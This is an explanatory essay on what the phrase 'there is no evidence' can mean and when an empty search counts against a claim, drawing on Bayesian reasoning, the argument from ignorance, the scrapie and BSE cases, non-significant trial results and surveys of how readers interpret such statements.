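# When an AI assistant should say there is no evidence for a claim

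## What "there is no evidence" can mean

A no-evidence statement is a sentence of the form "there is no evidence that P", where P is the claim in question. Doctors, scientists and journalists have long answered doubtful claims this way, and AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude now do the same when a user asks whether a supplement works or a rumour is true. Two examples show how much the form can cover:

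- There is no evidence that looking both ways before crossing a street reduces pedestrian deaths.
- There is no evidence that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism.

Both statements would pass as correct. No formal study has tested the street-crossing claim, because nobody has run a trial in which half the pedestrians cross without looking, but everyone rightly believes it. Researchers have tested the vaccine claim by comparing autism rates in very large groups of vaccinated and unvaccinated children, and they found no difference. Someone who knew nothing about either subject could not tell from the wording which claim to act on.

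The street-crossing example comes from *EBM's Six Dangerous Words* (Braithwaite, 2020), a physician's essay that the medical journal JAMA first published in 2013. EBM is evidence-based medicine, the movement to ground treatment decisions in systematic research, and the six words are "there is no evidence to suggest". Braithwaite counted 3,055 uses of the phrase in MEDLINE, a large index of medical papers, and objected that it is "ambiguous while seeming precise".

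### Five situations behind one sentence

Sometimes there is no evidence because nobody has tested the claim. Braithwaite's other examples include the untested claim that people with acute internal bleeding are less likely to die on the way to hospital in an ambulance than in a taxi. It is true to say there is no evidence for this, but that describes what researchers have chosen to study and gives no information about ambulances.

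Sometimes people have looked for evidence, but in a way that could have missed it. For *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma when jumping from aircraft* (2018), a deliberately comic trial with a serious point, researchers randomly assigned 23 volunteers to jump from an aircraft wearing either a parachute or an empty backpack. The aircraft were parked and the average drop was 0.6 metres, so nobody in either group died or suffered a major injury, and the parachutes showed no benefit. The trial lacked coverage, meaning how much someone has searched of the place where evidence would turn up if the claim were true. Real trials fail less obviously, usually by enrolling too few people. *Statistical significance and its critics* points out that a test may be unlikely to produce a statistically significant result (roughly, one that would be surprising if there were no effect) even where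 a meaningful effect exists. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, complains that many biologists forget this and read a non-significant result as evidence of no effect.

When a good search finds nothing, that can be evidence against a claim. After some researchers linked a virus, XMRV, to chronic fatigue syndrome, another team tested blood samples without knowing whose they were and published under a title beginning "Absence of evidence of XMRV virus infection". In *A cautionary tale of virus and disease*, a retrovirus specialist thought this title understated the result and suggested that the team had found "firm evidence of absence". Evidence of absence is any finding that makes a claim less likely. An empty search is stronger evidence of absence the more likely it was to find something if the claim were true.

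There may also be contrary evidence, which counts directly against the claim. *Zvi's Law of No Evidence*, an essay from the online forum LessWrong, discusses the claim that red light causes cancer. The useful reply is that a photon's energy depends on its frequency, and a photon of red light carries too little to do the kind of damage that ultraviolet does. Answering "there is no evidence" would leave out the best reason to disbelieve the claim. A very large study that measures an effect close to zero, as with the vaccine and autism, is arguably both contrary evidence and a good search that found nothing.

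Finally, "there is no evidence" can mean that there is some evidence, but less than the speaker requires. For example, people report having seen Bigfoot, and they produce footprints. One commenter on the LessWrong essay called this crappy evidence "but still evidence", and on that view it is false to say there is none. The speaker usually means that nothing offered so far meets a standard of proof (how strong evidence must be before one accepts a claim), but rarely states that standard.

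Confusing these situations can do practical harm. Braithwaite compares "there is no evidence" with the letter grades that the US Preventive Services Task Force gives to preventive care. The phrase could mean grade D, which Braithwaite describes as proven to have no benefit; grade I, where the science is inconclusive or insufficient; or grade C, a close call where the balance of benefits and harms differs from patient to patient. An insurer or doctor who mistakes an I for a D may refuse a treatment that works. Braithwaite adds that it can be sensible to use a cheap, harmless treatment without formal evidence.

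### Two senses of "evidence"

Part of the trouble is the word "evidence", which is sometimes used to mean only randomised controlled trials. *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma related to gravitational challenge* (Smith and Pell, 2003), a spoof published in the BMJ at Christmas, is the standard illustration. It predates the trial with the parked aircraft. Smith and Pell followed the usual procedure for a systematic review, searching Medline, Embase, the Cochrane Library and other databases for randomised controlled trials of parachutes. They found none and concluded that nobody had rigorously evaluated parachutes. They suggested that the most radical advocates of evidence-based medicine take part in a placebo-controlled trial.

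If "evidence" is used in the narrow sense of formal studies of an approved type, there was no evidence that parachutes work. Researchers tend to use the word this way among themselves. Hilda Bastian, writing for the health-education site Testing Treatments, explains that researchers who write "there is no evidence that" generally mean that the kind of evidence they would accept was missing or too scarce.

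In the broad sense, evidence is anything that should shift belief. *Rational Evidence*, by Yudkowsky, Nesov and Pace, defines it as any observation whose likelihood depends on whether the hypothesis is true. By this definition, what happens to people who fall from aircraft without them is clearly evidence about parachutes. The definition also covers much that institutions have good reason to exclude. In Yudkowsky's *Scientific Evidence, Legal Evidence, Rational Evidence*, a police commissioner tells a friend in confidence who runs organised crime in the city. No court would convict on that, but the friend would be foolish to ignore it and insult the man.

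The narrow sense can cause trouble when the listener has a decision to make. In *Doctor, There are Two Kinds of “No Evidence”*, Balan (2008) describes going to an oncologist with a relative who had done well on a chemotherapy drug. Balan expected the oncologist to weigh the lower risk of recurrence from staying on the drug against the higher risk of side effects. Instead, the oncologist said there was "no evidence" that more of it would help. According to the summary in *“No evidence” as a Valley of Bad Rationality*, Balan asked whether this meant that many studies had shown no benefit or that there were too few studies to tell, and the doctor did not understand the difference. We have only Balan's account, and the oncologist may have had better grounds than it suggests, but Balan was still right to ask.

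A rough test separates the two senses. *Heuristic*, another LessWrong essay, recommends replacing "no evidence" with "no reason" and checking whether the sentence is still plausible. "There is no evidence that holding on to the tail of a plane as it takes off is dangerous" might be defensible if evidence means a controlled study, but "there is no reason to think" it dangerous is absurd. The test works less well on subjects where common sense offers little guidance. A commenter on the essay pointed out that nobody could have known without research that there was no reason to think vaccines cause autism. Few medical treatments are as obviously effective as parachutes. Most help some patients modestly or don't help at all, which is why medicine came to insist on trials. Common sense counts as evidence in the broad sense, but how much it counts depends on how reliable it has been on similar questions.

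### Literal content and implied message

A no-evidence statement also conveys more than it literally says. Suppose a colleague asks whether the post has come and you answer, "I haven't seen any letters." Your colleague will assume that you have been past the letterbox, because the answer would be strange otherwise. Linguists use the term implicature for what a reader reasonably infers from a sentence beyond its literal meaning. A plainer term is implied message.

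Taken literally, "there is no evidence that this supplement helps" means only that support of some unstated kind is missing. But a reader may infer that competent people have looked for evidence and found none, and that the supplement therefore does not work. How many readers infer all of this is a question for experiments. A speaker can block the inference by adding a few words, such as "but nobody has studied it", and leaving them out can mislead readers even though the speaker has said nothing false.

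No-evidence statements are different from hedges, which are words or phrases that weaken a statement, such as "may" or "it is unclear whether". "This supplement may not work" is a hedged denial, and the reader can see the doubt in it. "There is no evidence that it works" may rest on just as little knowledge, but the wording doesn't show any doubt.

Listeners can misunderstand "there is no evidence" in more than one way. In *What we've got here is a failure to communicate scientific evidence*, Kaj Sotala imagines a layperson who tells a scientist about a wonderful new way to lose weight or raise children. The scientist answers that there is no scientific evidence for it. She means that there might be something in it, but the successes could be coincidence and most such ideas fail when tested, so for now it is best to assume that this one will too. The layperson hears a snob demanding years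 of expensive study when the proof is in plain view, and each leaves thinking the other is an idiot. The scientist doubted the idea because such ideas rarely work out, but her answer didn't include that reason.

### Alexander's complaint, Mowshowitz's law and a reply

The best-known attack on the phrase is an essay the blogger Scott Alexander published in December 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic, calling it a red flag for bad science communication. *The Trouble With 'No Evidence'* (CAV, 2021) reproduces its central passage. Alexander wrote that science communicators use "no evidence" both for things that are very likely true but that nobody has checked yet, and for things that hard evidence shows to be false. In his example, a reader sees "no evidence of human-to-human transmission of coronavirus", and a month later such transmission turns out to be common. The same happens with headlines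 about indoor dining and a more transmissible strain. By the time the reader sees "no evidence that 45,000 people died of vaccine-related complications", they have learned to take the phrase as a sign that the claim will soon prove true. Loose use of the phrase therefore also makes it less reassuring when it ought to reassure.

A day later, Alexander's *Addendum To "No Evidence" Post* discussed the Financial Times's use of "no evidence" in reporting on whether the Omicron variant was milder than its predecessor. It explains that the phrase meant one study had failed to reject the null hypothesis, the default assumption of no difference. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the consensus probability that Omicron was less lethal fell from 72% to 63% when the study came out, then recovered and reached 80%. The forecasters treated the study as one modest piece of evidence among several, while a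 reader of the headline might have thought the question depended on it alone.

Zvi Mowshowitz, another blogger, had gone further that May with what he called the Law of No Evidence, which *Zvi's Law of No Evidence* quotes: "Any claim that there is 'no evidence' of something is evidence of bullshit." *There is no no evidence* gives the reasoning behind the law. People seldom say there is no evidence for a claim unless somebody has already offered something that looks like evidence, so saying it is typically an attempt to rule that material out without discussing it. The essay recommends naming the particular evidence that is missing. It gives the example of an epidemiologist who, when pressed on Twitter about new virus variants in the United States, wrote that no detected cases had genetically matched certain strains and explained why the variants might still be present.

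Several LessWrong readers thought the law unfair. One pointed out that a person who says there is no evidence of Bigfoot may have examined the alleged sightings and found no evidence in them. Bigfoot was very improbable to begin with, so the burden of proof falls on believers, and saying they have not met it is a factual claim that others can check. Another reader did not think it evasive to say that, to the best of one's knowledge, nobody has presented evidence of Bigfoot that a reasonable person would find compelling.

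The reply seems right about the sentence, and Mowshowitz may well be right about many of the officials who said it in 2021. But his law applies poorly to AI assistants, because it depends on speakers choosing when to use the phrase, and an assistant mostly uses it because a user has asked about a claim. Alexander's complaint does apply, because the same phrase can be used for opposite situations even when the speaker is acting in good faith.

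### When the answer comes from an assistant

A newspaper article that uses the phrase "there is no evidence" usually also reports who looked, at what, and for how long. Someone who asks an assistant about a single claim may get only a short answer, and often sees nothing of the search behind it. Medical reviewers have a convention for this problem. In *Glycyrrhizic Acid Class Compounds in Immune Checkpoint Inhibitor Therapy*, a review of liquorice-derived drugs for liver injury in cancer patients, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) observe that a statement of absence is "worth only as much as the search behind it". They list the databases they searched and the date they stopped, 24 September 2026. They also distinguish between studies their search did not identify, outcomes a particular study did not report, and possible measurements that nobody has yet made. Readers have what they need to look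 for an earlier paper that the reviewers overlooked, and finding even one would prove a statement about the search wrong.

An assistant answering from memory has not run a search. It has only what it learned in training, which includes little or nothing from after a date called its knowledge cutoff. If a user asks about a drug trial that came out last month, the assistant can truthfully say only that it knows of no evidence, which is a much weaker claim than that none exists. Many assistants can now search the web, which helps, but a reader can't tell from "there is no evidence" whether the assistant opened thirty pages or none.

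People in a hurry also tend to stop at the first sentence. If an answer opens with "There is no evidence that this works" and only adds in the fourth sentence that nobody has tested it, many users will come away thinking it doesn't work. This error is over-closure, which means answering "no" when the search was too incomplete to justify it. The opposite error, under-closure, is answering "unknown" when a complete search justified "no". For example, a parent might ask whether the measles vaccine causes autism and first read that science cannot rule it out.

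## When finding nothing counts against a claim

Whether a "no" counts as over-closure depends on how good the search behind it was, and probability theory can make this precise. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that a herbal extract lowers blood pressure, and you search for supporting studies but find none. How far your confidence should fall depends on s, the chance that the search would find support if the claim is true, and f, the chance that it would find apparent support if the claim is false, perhaps because one small study got a positive result by chance.

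Suppose 300 of 1,000 claims like this one are true and 700 are false. If f is 5%, the search finds apparent support for 35 of the false claims and nothing for the other 665. If s is 90%, it finds support for 270 of the true claims and nothing for the other 30. The search therefore finds nothing for 695 claims, and only 30 of those, about 4%, are true. If s is just 10%, the search finds nothing for 270 of the true claims. It then finds nothing for 935 claims in total, and 270 of those, about 29%, are true.

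"We found no evidence" accurately describes the result of both searches, but the good search should leave you with very little confidence in the claim about the extract, while the poor one should barely change your view.

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new information, gives the general form. If H is the claim and P(H) is its probability before the search, then:

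P(H | nothing found) = P(H)(1 − s) / [P(H)(1 − s) + (1 − P(H))(1 − f)]

The top of the fraction is the chance that the claim is true and the search misses it. The bottom adds the chance that the claim is false and the search finds nothing, so it covers every way of coming back empty-handed. With a starting probability of 30% and f at 5%, the formula gives these results, alongside the matching figures for a search that does find something:

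| s | Probability after finding nothing | Probability after finding apparent support |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 30% |
| 10% | 29% | 46% |
| 50% | 18% | 81% |
| 90% | 4% | 89% |
| 99% | 0.4% | 89% |

In the top row, s equals f, so the search is as likely to find support for a false claim as for a true one, and its result is worthless. In the 10% row, finding support would count a good deal in the claim's favor, but finding nothing hardly counts against it. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, show that when a claim starts at even odds, a positive result is more convincing than a negative one if the test gives few false alarms but misses many real cases. Many clinical and psychological tests are like that, so people are often right to give more weight to a positive result than to a negative one.

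The starting probability matters too. Someone who was 90% sure that the extract works would still be about 49% sure after the good search found nothing. Repeating a poor search lowers the probability slowly. It would take about 42 independent searches with s at 10% to lower it as much as one search with s at 90%. Searches are also rarely independent, because people who type the same words into the same database will all miss the same study.

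All this contradicts the popular saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Downey rejects the saying in *Absence of Evidence*, using unicorns as an example. People have explored most of the world's land, so he estimates a 99% chance that they would have found unicorns if any existed. Finding none is then 100 times as likely if unicorns don't exist as if they do. The saying does hold for proof, since an empty search rarely reduces a probability to zero.

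People sometimes treat a lack of evidence for a claim as support for it. In 1942 Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, argued that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", because it suggested that they were waiting to strike together. But if sabotage would have made a secret network more likely, its absence must make one less likely. Warren's defenders can reply that he was comparing kinds of network. Suppose we give equal chances to a disciplined network that would wait, a loose one that would already have acted, and no network at all. When no sabotage occurs, the loose network is ruled out, and the chances of a disciplined network and of no network each rise from a third to a half. The chance that there is any network therefore falls from two thirds to a half.

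### The argument from ignorance

Every day, people reason from "there is no evidence that P" to "P is false" without going wrong. If the timetable for the 13:00 train from London to Newcastle does not mention Hatfield, you can safely conclude that the train doesn't stop there. Logicians call this kind of reasoning the argument from ignorance, and since John Locke they have mostly treated it as a fallacy. The stock example runs the other way round, concluding that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't.

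Cummings (2015), in *The Use of “No Evidence” Statements in Public Health*, sets out two conditions for finding nothing to count against a claim. The body of knowledge must be closed, meaning that it already contains everything relevant to the question, and someone must have searched it exhaustively. The timetable meets both conditions, because the railway lists every stop and a passenger can read the whole list in a few seconds. The argument about ghosts fails because nobody has a complete list of the things that exist.

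Closure is a matter of degree. Hahn and colleagues imagine asking the organiser of a staff picnic whether Smith is coming and getting the answer, "Smith hasn't said that he's not coming." If nobody has replied to the invitation yet, this answer is no evidence that he is coming. If everybody, including Smith, has replied, he is coming. Between these extremes, the answer is stronger evidence that he is coming when more people have replied.

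The two conditions determine s in the formula. It is roughly c times e, where c is the chance that a true claim would have left a trace in the records and e is the chance that the search would find a trace that was there. If both are 100%, so is s, and an empty search takes the claim's probability to zero. The logician's argument is sound in that case. But even a thorough search can't make up for looking where the evidence would probably not be. If you read every word of the records but a true claim had only a 30% chance of getting into them, s is 30%, and the probability of the herbal extract claim falls only from 30% to about 24%.

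In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, Oaksford and Hahn (2004) held that the textbook examples are "not unsound but simply weak", so the problem is not the form of the argument. In *The rationality of informal argumentation*, Hahn and Oaksford (2007) extended the idea to other supposed fallacies, such as begging the question, and said that their strength depends on their content.

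Their experiments suggest that ordinary people already reason somewhat this way. In the 2004 experiment, people found an argument that a drug was safe more convincing when it rested on 50 studies than when it rested on one. In the 2005 experiment, 73 students and staff at Cardiff University read short dialogues and rated how convinced a character should be, from 0 to 10. Arguments for a positive conclusion averaged 4.53, slightly higher than the 4.27 for negative ones. The average rose from 3.21 when the evidence came from an unreliable source, such as passers-by in a television interview, to 5.58 when it came from a reliable one.

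A second experiment, with 72 students, applied the form of the ghost argument to topics with different degrees of closure, including a library's electronic catalogue. The inference that a book is on the shelf because the catalogue does not list it as missing scored 6.16, although it has the same structure as the argument for ghosts. The inference that a book is missing because the catalogue does not list it as present scored only 4.0. These were small groups at one university judging tidy examples, but they clearly did not reject this form of argument on sight.

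### Did the scrapie study meet both conditions?

Cummings gives a real case that she says met both conditions. Scrapie, a fatal brain disease of sheep and goats, and Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a rare and fatal disease in humans, are both prion diseases, in which misfolded proteins cause other proteins to misfold. In 1987 Paul Brown and colleagues finished a 15-year study of CJD in France and a review of the world literature, and concluded that sheep do not pass scrapie to people. In Cummings's view, the study was long enough to close the body of knowledge and the review searched it exhaustively, so the absence of evidence amounted to proof. Risk assessors then argued by analogy that mad cow disease would not spread to humans either, but it did.

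The mistake about cows does not show that Brown's team was wrong about sheep. To test the team's conclusion about sheep, we have to ask what they would have seen if scrapie did occasionally infect people.

Even if people can catch scrapie from food, the study might have found nothing unusual. Kuru, a prion disease that people in Papua New Guinea caught through funeral cannibalism, can take 47 years to appear. Comoy, Mikol and colleagues (2015), in *Transmission of scrapie prions to primate after an extended silent incubation period*, reason that people who caught scrapie from food would also fall ill decades later. They would then be at the age when sporadic CJD, the common form with no known cause, is most frequent. Sheep have had scrapie for centuries, so despite the delay, people infected long before the study would have been falling ill while it ran. But doctors would probably have recorded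 them as sporadic cases, and the study could not have distinguished the two.

Researchers also compared CJD rates between countries. Australia and New Zealand have almost no scrapie, yet their rates are similar to those of countries where scrapie is common. This is good evidence that scrapie does not cause a large share of CJD, but much weaker evidence that it never causes any. CJD affects only about one or two people per million each year, so a comparison between countries would probably not reveal the effect if sheep were responsible for one case in fifty. So s was high for the claim that scrapie is a major cause of CJD and low for the claim that it is an occasional one. The statement "Scrapie is not transmissible to humans" denies both claims, but the comparison is strong evidence against only the first.

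The literature before 1987 also included a relevant case. Comoy and colleagues cite a 1977 report of a macaque that developed a prion disease six years after researchers injected it with brain tissue from a sheep with scrapie. A rhesus macaque and a chimpanzee that received the same material stayed healthy for nine years. The one sick monkey is evidence in the broad sense of the word, though it is weak evidence about people who eat lamb.

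Comoy and colleagues, including Brown, had expected to show that scrapie would not infect macaques. They injected a high dose of scrapie from an infected sheep into one macaque's brain and saw nothing wrong for more than nine years. Then the macaque became anxious and unsteady, and an examination after its death showed prion disease throughout its brain. If the team had stopped at nine years, as several earlier experiments had, it would have reported another negative result.

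The macaque was a single animal, and according to the paper, the result should be treated as a case report. Injecting tissue into a brain is also a far more severe exposure than eating it. But there is other laboratory evidence in *Evidence for zoonotic potential of ovine scrapie prions* (Cassard, Torres and colleagues, 2014). The team injected scrapie from six sheep into mice engineered to produce human prion protein. None of these mice became ill. When the team injected their brain tissue into more mice of the same kind, scrapie from four of the six sheep caused disease in some of them, and the resulting prions behaved just like those of sporadic CJD.

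Other researchers remain unconvinced that scrapie endangers people. *Infectious prions in brains and muscles of domestic pigs*, a 2025 paper, calls the barrier between scrapie and humans "strong, if not absolute". *Prion Diseases*, a 2021 review, finds no robust epidemiological evidence that scrapie is a risk to people, but adds that this view rests largely on the early comparisons between countries.

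The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reviewed the mouse study in 2015. Its *Scientific Opinion on a request for a review of a scientific publication* accepted that the results raise the possibility of transmission to humans, but found no evidence that it happens outside the laboratory. EFSA headlined the accompanying news release, *Scrapie*, "no evidence of threat to humans under real-life conditions". Further down, the release reported that it is not possible to assess the risk from eating sheep products. A reader who saw only the headline would have been reassured about a question that was still open.

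Nobody has identified a person who caught scrapie from a sheep, and if it happens at all it must be rare. But knowledge of the subject was incomplete in 1987 and still is. Cummings was right about the conditions but seems to have been wrong that scrapie met them. Applying them quickly is therefore risky, because 15 years of work and a review of the world literature look very much like a complete search.

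### Non-significant results

Scientists face the same problem when a study fails to find an effect. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, f is 5%. The counterpart of s is the study's statistical power, its chance of producing a significant result if an effect of a given size exists. A study with 90% power will miss an effect of that size one time in ten.

In a classic one-page note, *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, the medical statisticians Altman and Bland (1995) objected to calling trials "negative" when they had merely failed to reach statistical significance. They described a trial that compared a drug, octreotide, with an injection procedure for patients with bleeding veins. A calculation had suggested that the researchers needed 1,800 patients, but they recruited 100, which left the trial with a 5% chance of detecting a difference large enough to matter.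 The researchers still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, though their data were compatible with a difference in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

With those figures in the formula, s equals f, as in the top row of the table. The non-significant result alone should therefore have left everyone as unsure as before about whether a worthwhile difference existed.

This was an extreme case of a common fault. Altman and Bland cite a study of 71 trials that were published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 1978 and 1979 and had no significant results. Only 30% were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference between treatments, and trials from 1988 were no better.

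Treating non-significant results as evidence against a treatment can lead to avoidable deaths. Researchers ran 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, in people who had had a heart attack, and five reached significance. That was encouraging, because chance alone should have produced about one significant result if the drugs did nothing. But someone who counted the other 19 trials as evidence against the drugs would have thought the case for them poor. When researchers pooled the trials, they found that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%. Altman and Bland blame the non-significant results for a long delay before doctors appreciated what streptokinase could do.

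Statistical power is always relative to a particular effect size. A trial of 100 people may be nearly certain to detect a drug that cures everyone and nearly certain to miss one that helps one patient in fifty. A non-significant result is then strong evidence against the large effect but almost none against the small one, a difference that the phrase "no effect" hides. The CJD statistics on scrapie were similar.

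Some published papers make the mistake. *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research* (Farrar, Vernouillet and colleagues, 2023) examined 283 articles on animal behaviour that reported a non-significant result in the title or abstract. The abstracts contained 63 statements about what such a result meant for the wider question, and 18 of them (29%) were flat claims that there was no effect. The other 45 were more guarded, usually with a word like "suggest".

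Farrar and colleagues found higher figures when they looked at how abstracts reported the results themselves. Of 278 statements, 174 (63%) were of the type "the groups did not differ". Some of this is probably shorthand. A scientist who writes "there was no difference" may mean "no significant difference" and expect colleagues to understand, but outsiders may not. Papers also tend to drop the qualification in the abstract, which is the part most people read. Of 119 results that the main text correctly described as non-significant, 67 were reported as "no effect" in the abstract.

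In their survey, Farrar and colleagues classed "our results provide no evidence that X and Y are different" as a claim of no effect, but classed "no strong evidence" as a guarded statement. The first classification seems harsh, since the sentence does not literally deny a difference. But a study that narrowly misses significance often does contain some evidence of an effect, and then "no evidence" is untrue as well as misleading.

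Researchers have better tools for showing that an effect is absent, and Halsey recommends several to biologists. In an equivalence test, researchers decide in advance what effect size would be too small to matter, then check whether the data rule out anything bigger. A confidence interval gives the range of effects compatible with the data, so readers can see whether it includes important ones. A Bayes factor measures how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another, so it can favour "no effect", which an ordinary significance test never does.

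### When nobody knows the chance of success

One objection to the formula is that s is rarely known, so the numbers may look falsely precise. The designers of a drug trial can calculate its power, but nobody can say whether an afternoon's reading about a herbal extract had a 60% or an 80% chance of finding a good study.

A rough estimate of s is often enough, though. If you know only that the search had between a 70% and a 95% chance of success, the extract's probability falls from 30% to somewhere between 12% and 2%, a range narrow enough for most purposes. If s could be anywhere from 5% to 95%, the probability could be anywhere from 30% to 2%, and the honest course is to admit that you don't know what the empty search means.

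A speaker who cannot put a number on s can still report what was searched and whether a true claim would have left traces there. Downey describes how The Economist tested the idea that social media is a major cause of rising self-harm and suicide among teenage girls. Smartphones spread at different times in different countries, so if the idea were right, the increases should have come at different times too. The magazine found no link between the timing of the two. It gave no probability, but readers can see which trace it expected and judge whether national statistics would show it. Downey counts the result as evidence against the idea, though perhaps not strong evidence, because the test could have missed a real effect for other reasons.

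Sometimes a true claim would probably have left no trace. Few animals become fossils, so the lack of a fossil linking two species is only weak evidence that they don't share an ancestor. The philosopher Elliott Sober analysed this case in 2009. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, thinks such cases are a problem for the whole approach, because scientists who study the distant past do appeal to missing evidence, even though they seldom had much reason to expect any. Brewer's explanation is that these appeals are useful because they lead researchers to investigate related assumptions, which might include whether the traces could have survived. That may well be a good reason to investigate a gap, but it isn't a reason to become much more confident that the missing thing never existed.

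When an AI assistant answers from memory, finding nothing counts against a claim if its training data would probably have contained evidence had the claim been true. If a serving prime minister had died in office in 2015, thousands of news stories and reference works would mention it, so a model trained on such texts that recalls no such death has good grounds to say it didn't happen. If the question is whether a village councillor died that year, the model would probably recall nothing either way, so "I know of no evidence" gives the user no reason to believe that the councillor survived the year.

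## How readers interpret statements about missing or weak evidence

In November 1986 a new and fatal prion disease, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease"), appeared in British cattle. For most of the next ten years, officials told the public that there was no evidence people could catch it. In March 1996 the government told Parliament that people had caught it. The public inquiry reported that officials had answered every public concern by repeating this claim of no evidence and saying that beef was safe to eat, and it called this communication of risk "flawed".

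Officials were more careful in private. According to the European Environment Agency, a senior official at the agriculture ministry told colleagues in early 1988 that "we do not know whether" BSE could pass to humans. He said there was no evidence that it could, which was the part the public mostly heard, but that they could not say there was no risk.

Two statements by Kenneth Calman, the Chief Medical Officer, show how much a little extra information can change the message. In January 1994, after the press reported a suspected human case in a 15-year-old girl, Calman said the work done so far had produced "no evidence whatever" that BSE caused CJD, and "not the slightest evidence" that eating beef or hamburgers did. In October 1995 he again said there was currently no scientific evidence of a link, but added that because CJD has a long incubation period, the unit monitoring it would have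 to continue for some years. Cummings calls this a rare example of an official giving such a reason for caution.

Readers most needed to know about the incubation period. Someone who caught BSE from a hamburger in 1988 might not fall ill for decades, so the lack of confirmed human cases in 1994 was very weak evidence that beef was harmless. "On the basis of the work done so far" is a qualification too, but readers couldn't tell from it how little that work could have revealed. The 1995 statement was only a partial improvement, because Calman still called beef safe to eat in the sentence before the warning.

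The claim that there was "not the slightest evidence" is also doubtful. In 1990 vets at Bristol University identified BSE in a domestic cat. Scrapie had been common in British sheep for 250 years with no sign that it infected cats, so BSE could evidently infect species that scrapie did not. This weakened the analogy with scrapie that risk assessors relied on. The sick cat was evidence, in the broad sense, that people might be at risk, though it wasn't proof. The government's scientific advisers held an emergency meeting about the cat and concluded that any risk from beef was "minute" and that there was "no scientific justification" for avoiding it.

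Cummings thinks the widespread dismay in March 1996 suggests that many people had taken "no evidence of transmission" to mean "no transmission". That is plausible, but officials had also told the public outright that beef was safe, and people who had never believed them had reason to be angry too. We need experiments to find out how readers interpret the phrase itself.

### Cummings's survey

Cummings gave an anonymous questionnaire to 879 people aged 18 to 65 from a wide range of backgrounds. It contained eight short passages about public health, each with a statement that there was no evidence for something. The passages differed in whether they met her two conditions, a closed body of knowledge and an exhaustive search.

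One passage described a new asthma drug that researchers in several countries had tested on thousands of adults and children. An independent committee had considered all the results and found no evidence that the drug was unsafe. Readers ticked "yes", "no" or "don't know" to say whether the drug was safe, and explained their answer. Two easy questions about the text made the exercise look like a test of reading comprehension.

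Half of the passages were about real controversies and half were invented. The table shows the share of readers who accepted the inference in each case.

| Knowledge and search | Invented case | Real case |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, exhaustive search | 68.4% (asthma drug) | 71.4% (scrapie) |
| Closed, limited search | 33% (food additive) | 17.6% (genetically modified food) |
| Not closed, exhaustive search | 16.6% (food poisoning outbreak) | 25.3% (swine flu vaccine) |
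| Not closed, limited search | 10.3% (factory effluent) | 20% (BSE) |

The figures Cummings presents as the overall result seem to cover only the invented cases, because she also gives 33% for the food additive passage alone.

In both columns, most readers accepted the inference when both conditions held, and most rejected it otherwise. The order of the rows below the top one depends on the topic. Readers accepted the inference slightly more often for BSE, which met neither condition, than for genetically modified food, which met one. Their existing opinions probably affected their answers about the real cases. Genetically modified food was already controversial, and by the time of the survey it was well known that people had caught BSE.

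The written explanations suggest that many readers were considering relevant issues. A 50-year-old man compared BSE with asbestosis, which can appear 30 years after someone breathes in asbestos, and asked how anyone in the late 1980s could have known the incubation period of a human version. Others were stricter than the passages warranted. The food poisoning passage described an investigation of every food processing outlet the patients had mentioned, but one woman said it was unclear whether officials had looked at the local abattoirs.

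Cummings attributes the sharp drop below the top row to a known difficulty with double negatives. Readers have to infer "the vaccine is safe" from "no evidence that the vaccine is unsafe", and people make fewer inferences of this kind when the conclusion cancels out a negative. But the asthma passage had the same double negative, and 68.4% of readers accepted its conclusion. A simpler explanation, which Cummings also observes, is that readers noticed a flaw in the search or a gap in the knowledge and weighed it heavily.

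The acceptance and rejection figures add up to 100%, so the rejection figures presumably include people who ticked "don't know". A reader who rejected the inference did not necessarily think the product was dangerous.

A more serious limitation is that the passages told readers how good the search was. In the food additive passage, a scientist on television said there was no evidence of danger but had not read much of the extensive literature, which gave readers an obvious reason to distrust the claim. Each person also read all eight passages, which may have drawn their attention to the differences in the searches. The survey shows that people can use information about a search when they have it, but it doesn't test what they conclude from "there is no evidence that this additive is unsafe" on its own.

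This may explain an apparent contradiction in the paper. Before reporting the survey, Cummings writes that officials issue these statements knowing that "a guileless public will subconsciously conclude" that there is no danger. Afterwards, she describes the public as reasonably good at telling when that conclusion is justified. Both could be true, because people watching the news in 1990 heard the statement without a description of the search or a questionnaire that offered "don't know" as an answer.

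### Telling readers that the evidence is weak

Many doubtful claims have a little evidence behind them. A writer has to explain how weak that evidence is, and several randomised trials have compared ways of doing this.

Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding*, analysed answers from 543 people in the United States and 452 in Norway who did not normally wear glasses. The participants read a summary of a real study of whether wearing glasses reduces the chance of catching Covid-19. The study suggested that glasses might help slightly, but it had important limitations. One version of the summary had no explicit statement about the certainty of the evidence, which is how confident reviewers are that an estimate is close to the truth. A second described the certainty in the standard phrases that many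 medical reviewers use, and a third used everyday language such as "not very confident". Half the readers of each version also saw a margin of error.

One question asked whether readers agreed that not enough was known to be sure about the effects of glasses, and the correct answer was to agree. Among Americans who saw no margin of error, 67% agreed after reading the version with no comment and 89% after reading the plain one. The odds of agreeing rose from about 2 to 1 to about 8 to 1, an odds ratio of 3.86. In Norway the figures were 81% and 82%, an odds ratio of 1.02. Combining the two countries gives an odds ratio of 2.05 (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 3.57), which supports plain language but doesn't describe either country well.

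So many Norwegians agreed without seeing a statement about certainty that adding one could not have raised the number much. Holst and colleagues suspect that the translation explains this. The English text said that glasses "may reduce" the risk, while the Norwegian text said, in effect, that they "can possibly reduce" it. If they are right, Norwegians learned from one extra hedge roughly what Americans learned from a separate statement about certainty.

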